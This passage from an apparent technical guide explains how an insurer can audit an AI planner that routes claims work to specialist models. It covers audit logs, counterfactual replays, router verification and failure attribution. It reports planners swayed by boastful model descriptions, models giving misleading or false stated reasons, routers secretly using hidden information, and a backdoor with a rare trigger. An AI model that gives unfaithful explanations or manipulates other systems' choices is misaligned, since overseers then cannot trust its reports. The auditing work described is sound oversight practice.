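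*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures of whether an auditor can reconstruct what a system did. Two of them concern responsibility for an action, which is traced along a chain from whatever carried it out back to whoever started it. The chain for the disputed transcript has four links: talkscribe/pro-v3, the routing software, the planner and the claims handler.

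Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain an auditor can recover from the record. Attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered, counting back from the model and stopping at the first gap. Suppose the record of one claim supports the following:

| Action | Links in the chain | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Read the photographs | 4 | 4 |
| Transcribe the call | 4 | 4 |
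| Extract the letter's text | 4 | 4 |
| Translate the letter | 4 | 1 |

Attribution completeness is 75%, and chain depth is (4 + 4 + 4 + 1)/4 = 3.25. The translation counts as one link even if the record also names the handler, because nothing connects the handler to that translation. If the insurer had only a log of calls, completeness would be zero and depth would be 1.

Some outcomes don't fit a single chain. The translation depends on text that another model extracted from the letter, so an error in the translation could come from either model. Nian and colleagues would have the auditor recover a network of influences instead. The insurer can help by recording which earlier outputs each subtask used.

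A complete chain still doesn't help if its entries contain little. Nian and colleagues therefore measure coverage (the share of relevant actions in the record) separately from fidelity (the share of necessary fields kept for those actions). If an auditor needs all ten fields in the insurer's record, a log that lists every call but keeps only three of them has 100% coverage and 30% fidelity.

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the insurer forbids sending recordings outside its network but doesn't log where each model ran, an auditor can't tell whether anyone broke the rule.

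The auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the record. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | The system only adds entries and doesn't allow deletion or reordering |
| 2 | Each entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, so a change breaks the chain |
| 3 | The system also signs the entries, so an outsider can check them |

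Their own tool, Aegis, provides the highest level. It checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in 1,000 calls, which is negligible next to a language model's reply time. But Aegis recovers only part of the delegation chain, and the researchers have not yet fully audited a working system. The insurer should sign records as it writes them, since a signature added later can't show that an entry was unaltered before then.

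### Storage and personal data

The text in these records takes up little space. If the insurer handles 1,000 claims a day with four routing decisions each, and each record has 10 kilobytes of text, the text adds up to 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year. The insurer can avoid most of that by storing each description once and referring to it by its hash.

Recordings take up much more space. A five-minute call at ordinary telephone quality is about 2.4 megabytes, so copying 1,000 calls a day into the log would add nearly 900 gigabytes a year. The claim file already contains the recording, so the log needs only its hash and location.

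Leaving call recordings out of the log also protects claimants. A second copy of a call gives more people access to it, and staff may overlook that copy when they delete the claim. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. They suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but have not established which methods keep enough detail for an audit.

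The insurer can avoid much of the conflict for routing decisions by giving the planner less information. If the planner's prompt contains only the subtask type, the language and the length of the call, the insurer can record the whole prompt without revealing what the claimant said. If the prompt must include part of a letter, the insurer can encrypt that text with a separate key for each claim. Destroying the key later makes the text unreadable without breaking the chain of hashes.

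Hashing alone does not make personal data anonymous, because anyone could hash a list of common surnames and look for a match. The software should therefore mix a secret random value into the data before hashing it. Once the insurer destroys the original text, it can no longer replay that decision exactly, so it should run its replays before deleting anything and keep records longer if the law requires it.

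### Why the stated reason is not enough

Suppose the planner wrote that it chose talkscribe/pro-v3 because the model "offers the highest accuracy on any audio". That claim in the model's description may have led to the choice, or the planner might have picked the model because of its place in the list and then found a reason in the description.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edited models' prompts to find out what caused unexpected behaviour. One model described some code wrongly in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs. In models that write out their reasoning, the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict even from that reasoning, and in some cases the reasoning was misleading.

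A stated reason can also be false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidates with short profiles and say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

For complaints that were correct, Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and asked the model again. In one of three experiments, this led the model to choose that candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. The other two experiments found no clear difference. The stated reason seems to matter sometimes, but an auditor can't tell when from the reason alone.

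*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations help people predict the models' behaviour, although some are misleading. The insurer should therefore keep the planner's reason as a hypothesis to test. Having another language model read the record is a poor substitute for testing it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best method identified the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time.

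Examining the planner's internal activity may not answer the question either. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another model predict which prompt changes would alter the first model's behaviour.

### Replaying a decision

In a replay, the auditor reruns the recorded decision with one thing changed and checks whether the planner still makes the same choice. Only the planner has to run, and the auditor doesn't need to send the audio to any transcription model, so a replay takes little compute and puts no further personal data at risk.

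For the disputed call, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Load the recorded planner version, settings and prompt, and run the decision 100 times without changes.
2. Make one change to the candidate list and keep everything else the same.
3. Run the changed version 100 times, alternating with the unchanged runs so that any drift in the planner's service affects both.
4. Read the chosen model from each reply by the same rule, and count unclear replies separately.
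5. Compare how often the planner chose talkscribe/pro-v3 in each version.

The fourth step needs care. Rastogi found that an early version of the software that read the models' choices returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the replies that could be checked.

The auditor can repeat the process with several changes. To test the effect of order, the auditor rotates the list so that each of the four models appears in each position in 25 runs. Replacing the models' names with random codes tests the effect of names, and removing likes and downloads from every description tests the effect of popularity. Finally, the auditor rewrites talkscribe's description neutrally, for example as "Speech-recognition model for English; accepts recordings of up to five minutes".

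The neutral version should keep every checkable fact. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the planner responded to the loss of praise or the loss of information. In one of Rastogi's experiments, adding an irrelevant sentence to a candidate affected the choice more when the model had criticised that candidate than when it had not mentioned it. The auditor should therefore also try a version of talkscribe's description that changes the wording but keeps the praise.

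Suppose the results are these:

| Version | Runs in which the planner chose talkscribe (of 100) | Difference from the original, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | – |
| Order rotated | 88 | −4 ± 8 |
| Names replaced with codes | 90 | −2 ± 8 |
| Likes and downloads removed | 95 | +3 ± 7 |
| Description reworded, boast kept | 89 | −3 ± 8 |
| Description rewritten neutrally | 31 | −61 ± 11 |

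The margins are 95% confidence intervals. For the neutral description, the calculation is

0.92 − 0.31 ± 1.96 √(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) ≈ 0.61 ± 0.11

The boast therefore raised talkscribe's share of the choices by about 50 to 72 percentage points. Without it, the planner chose talkscribe about as often as if it were picking at random from four models. None of the other changes had a clear effect, although they could still have had effects of a few percentage points.

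This shows what influenced the choice, but not whether talkscribe was a bad model or whether its developer meant to mislead anyone, since a boast can be true.

### Position, input formats and combined effects

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, used a similar method to study how five recent language models choose between tools. They changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and balanced the order of the options. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models chose the first one in 92% to 100% of trials.

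Such a strong preference can hide other effects. If the planner always picks the first model, rewriting a description will seem to make no difference, even though it might matter when position doesn't decide the choice. Li and colleagues had this problem with Qwen3.7-Plus and treated the effects of some changes as unknown instead of zero.

To separate the two influences, they used a formula for the probability that the planner picks option *i*:

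*P*(*i*) = exp(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if option *i* has the wording under test and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of that wording, and γᵢ is the advantage of position *i*. The denominator sums over all the options. A computer finds the values of β and γ that best fit the recorded choices.

In the talkscribe example, the order was the same with both descriptions, so the auditor can estimate β directly from the odds:

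β = ln(0.92/0.08) − ln(0.31/0.69) ≈ 3.24

The boast multiplied the odds of choosing talkscribe by e³·²⁴, or about 26.

Li and colleagues found the largest effects in the tools' input fields. Renaming an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices to between 1% and 10%, while "receiver" left it at 35% to 51%. The models may have taken "recipient_id" to mean a code instead of an email address. The earlier study *BiasBusters* (2025) found that descriptions mattered more than names or input fields, so which feature matters most probably depends on the planner and the task. The insurer's records should include the input formats the planner saw, since these could also affect its choice of model.

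Changing one thing at a time can also miss combined effects. A boast and a high download count might each have little effect alone but together get a specialist chosen. If no single change explains a decision, the auditor can make two changes at once and compare the result with the effect of each change alone.

The insurer may later add test scores to the descriptions the planner reads. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether a planner uses such information. Swapping the scores attached to actions in an agent's history changed the agent's decisions, but moving each action to a new place in the history with its score still attached did not. The auditor could likewise swap the scores of talkscribe and harbour/phone-calls. If the planner's choice doesn't follow the scores, the planner is probably relying on something else.

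### When the planner varies from run to run

An auditor can learn very little from a single rerun. A planner that picks talkscribe 92% of the time will pick another model about once in 12 runs even if nothing has changed, so the auditor needs to compare how often the planner picks each model over many runs.

The number of runs an auditor needs depends on the size of the effect. The 61-point difference would still be clear with only ten runs of each version, because the margin of error would be about ±33 points. The auditor would need about 170 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92% to 82%. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 replies for each version of a prompt. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such tests, cost them roughly $1 to $2.

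Setting the temperature to zero makes most planners more consistent, but if the insurer normally runs its planner at a higher temperature, the replays no longer test the planner as the insurer uses it. The auditor should therefore use the recorded settings. If the planner always gives the same answer at those settings, replaying one decision 100 times adds no information, so the auditor should instead replay 100 different decisions, once each with every version of the list.

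Claims about how the planner generally behaves also need evidence from different decisions. A hundred reruns of the disputed call show only how the planner handled that call. The boast might matter less for a call in Estonian, which talkscribe can't transcribe. For this reason, Li and colleagues used 50 requests for each kind of task.

An auditor who tests many changes will find some apparent effects by chance. If 20 changes make no real difference, on average one will still fall outside its 95% margin. The auditor should retest any surprising result on fresh runs before acting on it.

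Replays also become harder with time, because a provider may withdraw the version of the planner that made a decision or alter the service behind it, and the auditor then can't recreate the original conditions. The insurer could replay a random sample of decisions each month instead of waiting for a complaint.

When ordinary software chooses a model by measured score, the auditor does not need these repetitions. The auditor can apply the same rule to the recorded table and check that it selects the same model. In the *Brain API* test, the researchers reproduced all ten decisions from their records in a similar way.

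### CascadeLedger's paired tests

The talkscribe replay changes information that the planner was supposed to read. An auditor may also want to know whether a router used information it should not have had. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *CascadeLedger*.

In a cascade, a router tries a cheap model first and pays for a checking model or a more expensive model only if necessary. The router should not have access to an answer before paying for it, or to the correct answer at any point. If it does, it will perform better in tests than in real use, and the log may not reveal the problem.

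CascadeLedger runs each decision twice with the same request, visible results, remaining budget and random seed, changing only a hidden item, such as the expensive model's answer. If the router acts differently before it should have access to that item, the hidden information must have reached it.

The researchers planted faults to test the method. Checking the log alone found none of the cases in which a router read hidden information without recording it. Adding the paired runs caught 99.82% of them, with no false alarms on clean records. Correcting the records changed the conclusion about the policies' quality and cost in 784 of 2,304 deliberately corrupted comparisons (34%).

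The insurer could use the same idea after replacing model names with codes. The auditor would change the names on the private list but keep the codes and everything else the planner sees. If the planner's choices changed, the names would be reaching it some other way. If a hosted planner doesn't let the auditor fix the random seed, the auditor would have to compare shares over many runs.

The method tests only the hidden items that the auditor thinks to change, and it works only if the recorder doesn't falsify the record. Hu and colleagues also tested it mainly on cascades of small language models and on faults they had planted themselves.

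### Checking an outside router with VeriRouter

An insurer that uses a commercial routing service can't replay routing decisions this way, because the service keeps its candidate list and selection method private. *VERIROUTER* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a customer check that such a router followed the rules it committed to, without seeing those rules. The system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it.

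VeriRouter works with routers that keep a private index of example requests, each linked to a model. For a new request, the router searches the index for similar examples, and the models linked to them become eligible. The process has five steps:

1. The router publishes a cryptographic commitment to its index and to the text it may add to customers' requests. An independent auditor inspects both privately and approves them.
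2. The customer sends a request, and the router chooses an eligible model.
3. The router proves that the search made this model eligible. It also proves that it kept the customer's messages intact and added only approved text.
4. The model's provider signs its answer together with a commitment to the request it received.
5. The customer checks the proofs and the signature.

Recording routing decisions and replaying them would expose a router that sent a request to a cheap, ineligible model, inserted an unapproved advertisement or altered the answer before returning it.

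The selection proof took 21.92 seconds on average on a machine with 32 virtual processors, compared with nearly eight hours for the fastest general-purpose proof system that could finish the job. Most of the 21.92 seconds overlaps with the time the model spends writing its answer, so the customer's wait is much shorter:

| | Average time |
|---|---|
| Produce the selection proof | 21.92 seconds |
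| Produce the proof about added text | 4.24 seconds |
| Check everything, for the customer | 0.012 seconds |
| Extra wait per turn, with a new selection each turn | 4.08 seconds |
| Extra wait per turn, with one selection for the whole conversation | 0.11 seconds |

Without these checks, an average turn took 28.68 seconds, so selecting a model each time made it about 14% longer. The delay would be more noticeable for short jobs. If a model translated a letter in three seconds, the insurer would still have to wait while most of the selection proof was generated. Proofs for 1,000 letters a day would also occupy the 32-processor machine for about six hours.

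VeriRouter proves that the router followed its rules, but not that the rules are good. If the index links insurance letters to a poor translation model, every proof can be valid even though every translation is bad. The customer has to rely on the auditor who approved the index. Yao and colleagues also prove only that the chosen model was eligible. If five models are eligible, the router can pick the one whose provider pays the highest commission.

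The proofs cover a search of an index, so they would not explain why a language-model planner chose one description over another. The insurer would still need replays for its own planner.

VeriRouter also assumes that model providers are honest and don't collude with the router. This may be reasonable for a few established companies with reputations to protect, but there is no such assurance for providers on an unvetted hub. A dishonest provider could sign a cheaper model's answer as if it came from the advertised one and pass every check. Yao and colleagues suggest adding protected hardware or a proof of the model's own computation where providers can't be trusted. If the insurer can download the model, running a pinned copy on the insurer's own machines is simpler.

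## Judging the planner's choices and tracing failures

Replays can explain a planner's choices, but they don't show whether the insurer gains anything by letting the planner choose. If one model is best for nearly every call, the insurer could use it for all of them. The insurer would then have fewer models to screen, and no model's author could win work with a flattering description.

### Headroom, regret and gap closure

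Suppose the insurer has three translation models and runs each on the same 200 test letters. The single best model, the one with the highest overall score, translates 160 letters correctly, or 0.80. For each letter, a perfect selector would pick a model that translates it correctly, if there is one. At least one of the three models is right on 180 letters, so the perfect selector would score 0.90. The planner, which also chooses a model for each letter, gets 152 right, or 0.76.

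Three measures follow from these scores:

- Headroom is the most that choosing could add: 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.
- Regret is how far the planner falls short of the perfect selector: 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14.
- Gap closure is the share of the headroom that the planner captures: 1 − regret/headroom = 1 − 0.14/0.10 = −0.4.

A gap closure of 1 means the planner matches the perfect selector, and 0 means it only matches the single best model. With a gap closure of −0.4, the insurer would get eight more letters right by sending every letter to one vetted model.

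These measures come from research on software that picks an algorithm for each problem. A higher score can mean better or worse selection, depending on the formula. One formula in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) gives 0 to the perfect selector and 1 to the single best algorithm, so a reader needs to know which version a router's seller has used.

The insurer can also apply the measures to its 200 test calls. Harbour/phone-calls gets 176 right, and at least one of harbour and voxline/english-large gets 188 right, so the headroom is 0.06. Only voxline is right on 12 calls, and only harbour on 30. A planner that picked between them at random would average 167 correct calls, which is a gap closure of −0.75. To beat harbour, a planner would have to identify the calls that suit voxline before either model had transcribed them.

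Gap closure is unreliable when headroom is small. If the headroom on 200 letters were only 0.02, or four letters, one more correct translation would raise gap closure by 0.25, so the insurer should also look at the plain scores. As in its earlier tests, it should pick the single best model on one set of letters and compare it with the planner on another.

No planner can capture all the headroom, because a perfect selector chooses after seeing the answers. Suppose two models each have an even chance of translating a difficult letter correctly, and their answers vary independently. A perfect selector that sees both answers can pick a correct one 75% of the time, but a planner that must choose a model beforehand can't do better than 50%. Chen (2026) measured this effect in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, using 11 open models that each answered every question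 30 times. On three benchmarks, the perfect selector scored 0.37, 3.54 and 5.10 percentage points higher than the best possible advance choice.

### The Routeability Audit Protocol

The Routeability Audit Protocol, published in November 2026, is a set of checks on whether choosing a model for each request is worthwhile. In *Routeability Before Routing*, Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026) applied it to 66 language models and four benchmarks. They trained a router on the text of the questions and repeated this with 30 different splits of the questions into training and test sets.

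| Benchmark | Subject | Single best model | Perfect selector | Headroom | Router's gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.803 | 0.996 | 0.193 | −0.135 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.903 | 0.994 | 0.091 | −0.147 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 0.951 | At most 1 | At most 0.049 | −0.324 |
| Omni-MATH | Competition maths | 0.722 | 0.922 | 0.200 | +0.081 |

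The router did worse than the single best model on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, Omni-MATH, it scored about 1.4 percentage points higher, but this gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0912).

GPQA and Omni-MATH have almost the same headroom, so headroom alone doesn't show that a router can learn to use it. One difference is that models tie for the top score more often on GPQA. More than half of the 66 models share the top score on a typical GPQA question, and only 1.1% of GPQA questions have a single winner, compared with 8.4% in Omni-MATH. Ties may make it harder for a router to learn which models suit which questions, although Lu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of ties.

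Gap closure can also be high when the models are poorly chosen. On Omni-MATH, the researchers compared eight models picked for their differences with the eight strongest. The varied group had better gap closure, partly because its best single model was easier to beat, but its router scored 8 percentage points lower. The insurer could improve its planner's gap closure by removing harbour from the catalogue, but its transcripts would get worse.

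Lu and colleagues tested trained routers on single text questions, not planners that read descriptions. A planner might do better, because it can read that a model was made for telephone calls, or worse, because praise and popularity can sway it. The planner that Smirnova and colleagues tested chose the same weaker model for every question about an image, so its gap closure on that task must have been negative.

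Trained routers have done somewhat better elsewhere. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and found that several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the average scores as 68.01 for the single best model, 71.94 for the best router and 91.64 for the perfect selector, so that router's gap closure is about 0.17. Using the best model for each dataset, picked with hindsight, would have scored 73.10.

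*The Routing Plateau* (2026) offers an explanation. The 21 methods it tested learned broad patterns, such as which models are generally strong, but struggled to identify which model would succeed on a particular hard question. The paper suggests giving routers evidence from a model's first attempt. The insurer already gathers such evidence when it compares two transcripts of the same call.

### One model for each kind of subtask

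Choosing the right model may improve results more when the options are specialists in different kinds of data than when they are 66 general language models. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) found that models in groups of specialists differed much more in behavior than models in real-world groups of the same size. No single model could handle all of the insurer's photographs, calls and letters equally well.

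But an operator can capture much of that headroom with a fixed table that names one model for each type of subtask. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 language models 294 questions covering seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. On 29 questions, the best single model was wrong and another was right. Using one fixed model for each type of task recovered 21 of these, or 72% of the gap. Choosing by language as well recovered two more, leaving six that a more sophisticated router might recover.

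The table that Lee finally adopted got 262 questions right for $3.33, while the single best model got 245 right for $7.69. These results are probably too favourable, because Lee built and tested the tables on the same questions. When Lee ran everything twice with identical settings, 5.37% of the scores changed, so a router's apparent gain of a point or two may not be real.

The insurer should start with the same kind of table, assigning harbour to English calls, one model to Portuguese letters and one to photographs. It should let the planner choose between approved models only if tests on new claims repeatedly show a gain large enough to justify screening the extra models. A general-purpose assistant on an open hub may have no such table for unusual requests, so even a mediocre planner can be useful there.

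### Which decisions to review by hand

Even with a fixed table, the planner still decides which subtasks to create and what to tell the handler. With 1,000 claims a day, the insurer's staff could review these each month:

| Claims to review | Number a month | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all claims | 300 | Estimate the overall failure rate |
| Refusals, large payments and accusations of fraud | 100 | Find the most harmful errors |
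| Rare or unexpected choices and subtasks | 50 | Find bad plans and manipulated choices |
| First jobs given to a new model | 50 for each model | Catch problems that testing missed |
| Complaints about the assistant's findings | All | Find errors that the samples missed |

At 15 minutes a claim, 500 reviews take 125 hours, a little less than one full-time job. If 1% of claims contain a failure, the random sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. For a fault that affects one claim in 10,000, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger, the chance is about 3%.

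The insurer should calculate its overall failure rate from the random sample alone. Suppose staff find 6 failures in the 300 random claims and 9 in the 100 serious ones. The random sample gives an overall rate of about 2%. Combining the samples would give 3.75%, which is too high because serious claims make up a quarter of the combined sample but only about 5% of the insurer's claims.

Reviewers should judge each answer before they learn which model produced it. The insurer can also run its other approved models on the calls and letters in the random sample to get fresh figures for headroom and gap closure, provided that those models run on its own machines. A second person should independently review about a fifth of the claims, since reviewers may disagree about what went wrong.

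Some changes should trigger a wider review straight away. One is a sudden rise in how often the planner picks a model. If a model normally gets 20% of 1,000 daily jobs, chance alone will rarely take its share above about 24%:

0.20 + 3 √(0.20 × 0.80/1,000) ≈ 0.24

A storm can bring in hundreds of similar claims at once, so the insurer should adjust this limit after a few months of ordinary data.

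Suppose that within two days of a new translation model's approval, the planner is choosing it for 70% of translations. The model may be better, or its author may have tuned its description to get it chosen. The insurer should go back to the previous model for now, rerun some of the planner's choices with a neutral description, and have a translator compare both models' versions of 50 letters.

Other triggers could include an update to the planner, two failures with the same cause in one month, or any error that would have changed a serious decision. With a fixed table, each model's share depends only on the subtasks the planner creates, so the insurer should watch the subtasks instead. For example, a sudden rise in letters labelled as Spanish might mean the planner is misidentifying the language.

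### Tracing one failure

Suppose one of the sampled claims concerns an accident in Spain, and the claimant had the car inspected at a garage in Portugal. The assistant reported that the garage's letter described damage to the rear door, while the photographs and the call were about the front door, so the handler suspected fraud. A reviewer who reads Portuguese finds that the letter says "porta dianteira", which means "front door".

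The fault could be in the subtask, the choice of model, the specialist's work or the merging of the answers. The auditor follows the letter through the record:

| Step | Recorded result | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask | Translate the letter from Spanish | Wrong language |
| Choice | The approved model for Spanish | Correct for the stated language |
| Extraction | "porta dianteira" | Correct |
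| Translation | "rear door" | Wrong |
| Merging | The letter and photographs disagree | Consistent with the translation |

The planner wrote its plan before any model read the letter, and guessed the language from the country of the accident. The auditor changes "Spanish" to "Portuguese" and reruns the claim from that point. The software now picks the Portuguese model, which translates the phrase as "front door", and the final reply reports no conflict. The error was therefore in the subtask. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for this kind of rerun because a plausible reading of the record can be wrong.

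If the planner had named the right language and the Portuguese model had still written "rear door", the auditor would need to determine whether the planner chose badly or the model translated badly. Running the other approved models on the letter would show whether any of them could translate it. But a better translation would not prove that the planner chose badly, because a choice is at fault only if the information available at the time favoured another model. Harbour, for example, gets 12% of calls wrong and is still the right choice for a call in English, because nobody can tell beforehand which calls it will fail on.

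The merging step would be at fault if the translation said "front door" and the reply said "rear door". This step deserves extra scrutiny because merging consistently got the lowest scores when Gao and colleagues had a language model score how well planners split work, assigned it and merged the results.

Smirnova and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about images. Answers were right 92.3% of the time when the planner treated the question as one subtask, and 62.5% when it added a captioning subtask. The higher figure comes from only about 15 prompts. The team suspects the planner lost information while combining the outputs. The handler's screen should therefore show each model's output beside the planner's summary.

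### When a failure has more than one cause

Suppose the insurer's software also checks the language of every letter and should have stopped this one. Researchers use different rules to assign blame for such a failure. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. If an instruction already contains the error and the recipient carries it out, they blame the instruction. Under this rule, the planner's plan is at fault.

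Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they blame that component. Under their rule, the language check is at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that many failures have several plausible explanations.

The insurer should record both faults because it needs to repair both. It can have the software detect the language after extracting the text and stop the translation if there is a mismatch. Who should compensate the claimant is a separate question.

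### How well automatic tracing works

Reading long records by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The Who&When dataset (2025) contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. For each run, a method must identify the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. But the records contain only what the agents wrote, not the instructions and material they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from these records.

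TraceElephant is a set of 220 failures with full records and software for rerunning them. LongRCA Bench has 1,140 failures with much longer records, averaging 156 steps. Both sets contain failures that occurred naturally. *Who&When Pro* instead replays the start of a successful run and then inserts an error, so the error's location is known. It has 12,326 failed runs produced this way.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to find the faulty step from the words in each record. It did very well on the inserted errors and much worse on natural ones:

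| Failures | Method | Responsible agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, inserted errors | RecordRoute | – | 90.86% |
| TraceElephant, natural | RecordRoute | – | 27.06% |
| TraceElephant, natural | Language-model agent reading the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, natural | The same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, natural | Best of six methods | 51.1% | 24.1% |

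Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain why inserted errors can be easy to find. They built a simple classifier that reads one step at a time, so it can't check whether that step contradicts an earlier one. In the two Who&When Pro systems that record the agent's reasoning, it still found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. In one of these systems, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

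Xu and Gao trained models on this system's failures, and the models learned to rely on that flaw. They scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. RecordRoute also scores each step separately by its words, so much of its success on inserted errors may come from similar clues.

The results on natural failures are a better guide for the insurer, but they also need to be discounted somewhat. In the TraceElephant test, the language-model agent found the exact step in 30.3% of cases when it was given the correct answer to the original task, and in 26.1% when it wasn't. On LongRCA Bench, the best method was right 51.1% of the time, but always naming the most common culprit for each source of failures would have been right 40.3% of the time.

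People also struggle to agree on the exact step. Two annotators independently examining the same LongRCA failure named the same step in 40.3% of cases and the same role in 66.1%, and experts then settled the disagreements. The best models available in late 2026 would probably do better than the older or cheaper ones the automatic methods used.

Fuller records helped more than reruns in these tests. Removing the inputs that agents had received from the records cut the TraceElephant agent's accuracy at identifying the exact failing step from 30% to 19%. If the insurer's record had lacked the instruction to translate from Spanish, the auditor would have seen only a bad translation and might have suspended a model that was never meant for the job.

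A claim has only about six steps, so a person can trace a failed one without much help. An automatic tool is more useful for sorting hundreds of failures by likely cause. Before relying on one, the insurer should test it on real failures that its staff have already traced, since a tool that finds errors inserted on purpose may miss ones that occur naturally. The auditor should still correct the suspected step and rerun the claim before changing the catalogue.

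## Deciding who answers for a harm

An insurer that finds the faulty component knows what to repair, but not who owes the customer money or an explanation. In the disputed call that talkscribe/pro-v3 transcribed in the assistant's first weeks, for example, the customer said the front door was not damaged. The model left out the "not", so the assistant reported a conflict between the call and the photographs. A handler read the report and refused the €3,000 claim without listening to the recording.

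| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | What they had said, but not that software had transcribed it | Correct the transcript, if the insurer had shown it to them |
| Insurer (the operator) | That nobody had tested talkscribe on its calls | Test the model, compare two transcripts, or have the handler listen before refusing |
| Planner's developer | That planners can favour boastful descriptions, but nothing about this call | Warn customers, and train the planner to discount praise |
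| Hub | Which account uploaded the model, but not how the insurer would use it | Ask authors for evidence of their accuracy claims |
| Model's author | Which recordings they had used for training and tests | Publish error rates, and warn about telephone calls |

The insurer had the most chances to prevent the refusal. But none of the five knew this model would drop this word, and each can point to something another party should have done.

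### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines don't fit the usual way of assigning blame. Normally, a machine's maker is responsible if it doesn't work as described, and its user is responsible for misusing it. Both rules assume that somebody controls the machine, which means knowing how it will behave and being able to act on that knowledge. A learning machine gets its behaviour from data and experience, not from rules written by a programmer. If neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do, it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

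Matthias's argument partly fits the talkscribe case. The model's author never wrote an instruction to drop negations, and nobody could have predicted this error by reading the model's weights. But Matthias was especially concerned with machines that keep learning in use, and the insurer's pinned copy doesn't change, so the insurer could have measured how often it fails. The insurer later tested talkscribe on 200 calls, and the model got 51 wrong.

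Responsibility can also become unclear when many people contribute to a result, even if no learning machine is involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum named it as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisited the four barriers for machine learning.

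All four appear in the talkscribe case. Five parties contributed to the refusal. The insurer may dismiss the lost word as a bug, as if nobody could be expected to prevent software errors. The handler can blame the computer, which reported the conflict. The author can own the model while disclaiming liability for it in the licence.

The problem is harder when the contributors belong to separate organisations. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe how each organisation in such a chain has a limited "accountability horizon". Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, explains that a company may not know the whole chain it belongs to. The insurer can see talkscribe's account name but not where its training recordings came from, and talkscribe's author can't see that an insurer uses the model.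 Researchers can't see much more. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on how these organisations are connected as underdeveloped.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why warnings fail to reach the end user. A supplier may keep a risk secret for commercial reasons, may not know about the risk, or may supply a component that becomes risky only in combination with others. Talkscribe might be adequate for captioning holiday videos, but its errors became harmful when an insurer began refusing claims because of them.

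### The reply that the operator chose to delegate

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) rejects Matthias's conclusion. Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that people can extend to new technology. They can ask each other for explanations, criticise carelessness and demand changes even when nobody had full control of the outcome.

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) replies more directly that commanders can have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm those weapons do, and that people in charge can be responsible because they are in command. By the same reasoning, the insurer is responsible because it let a planner choose untested models and let handlers refuse claims based on the results. It only had to foresee that speech models sometimes get words wrong, not that this particular word would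 be missing.

This reply works well for the talkscribe case. The error may have been unpredictable, but the customer lost money because people at the insurer chose to act on an unchecked transcript, and they could have chosen differently.

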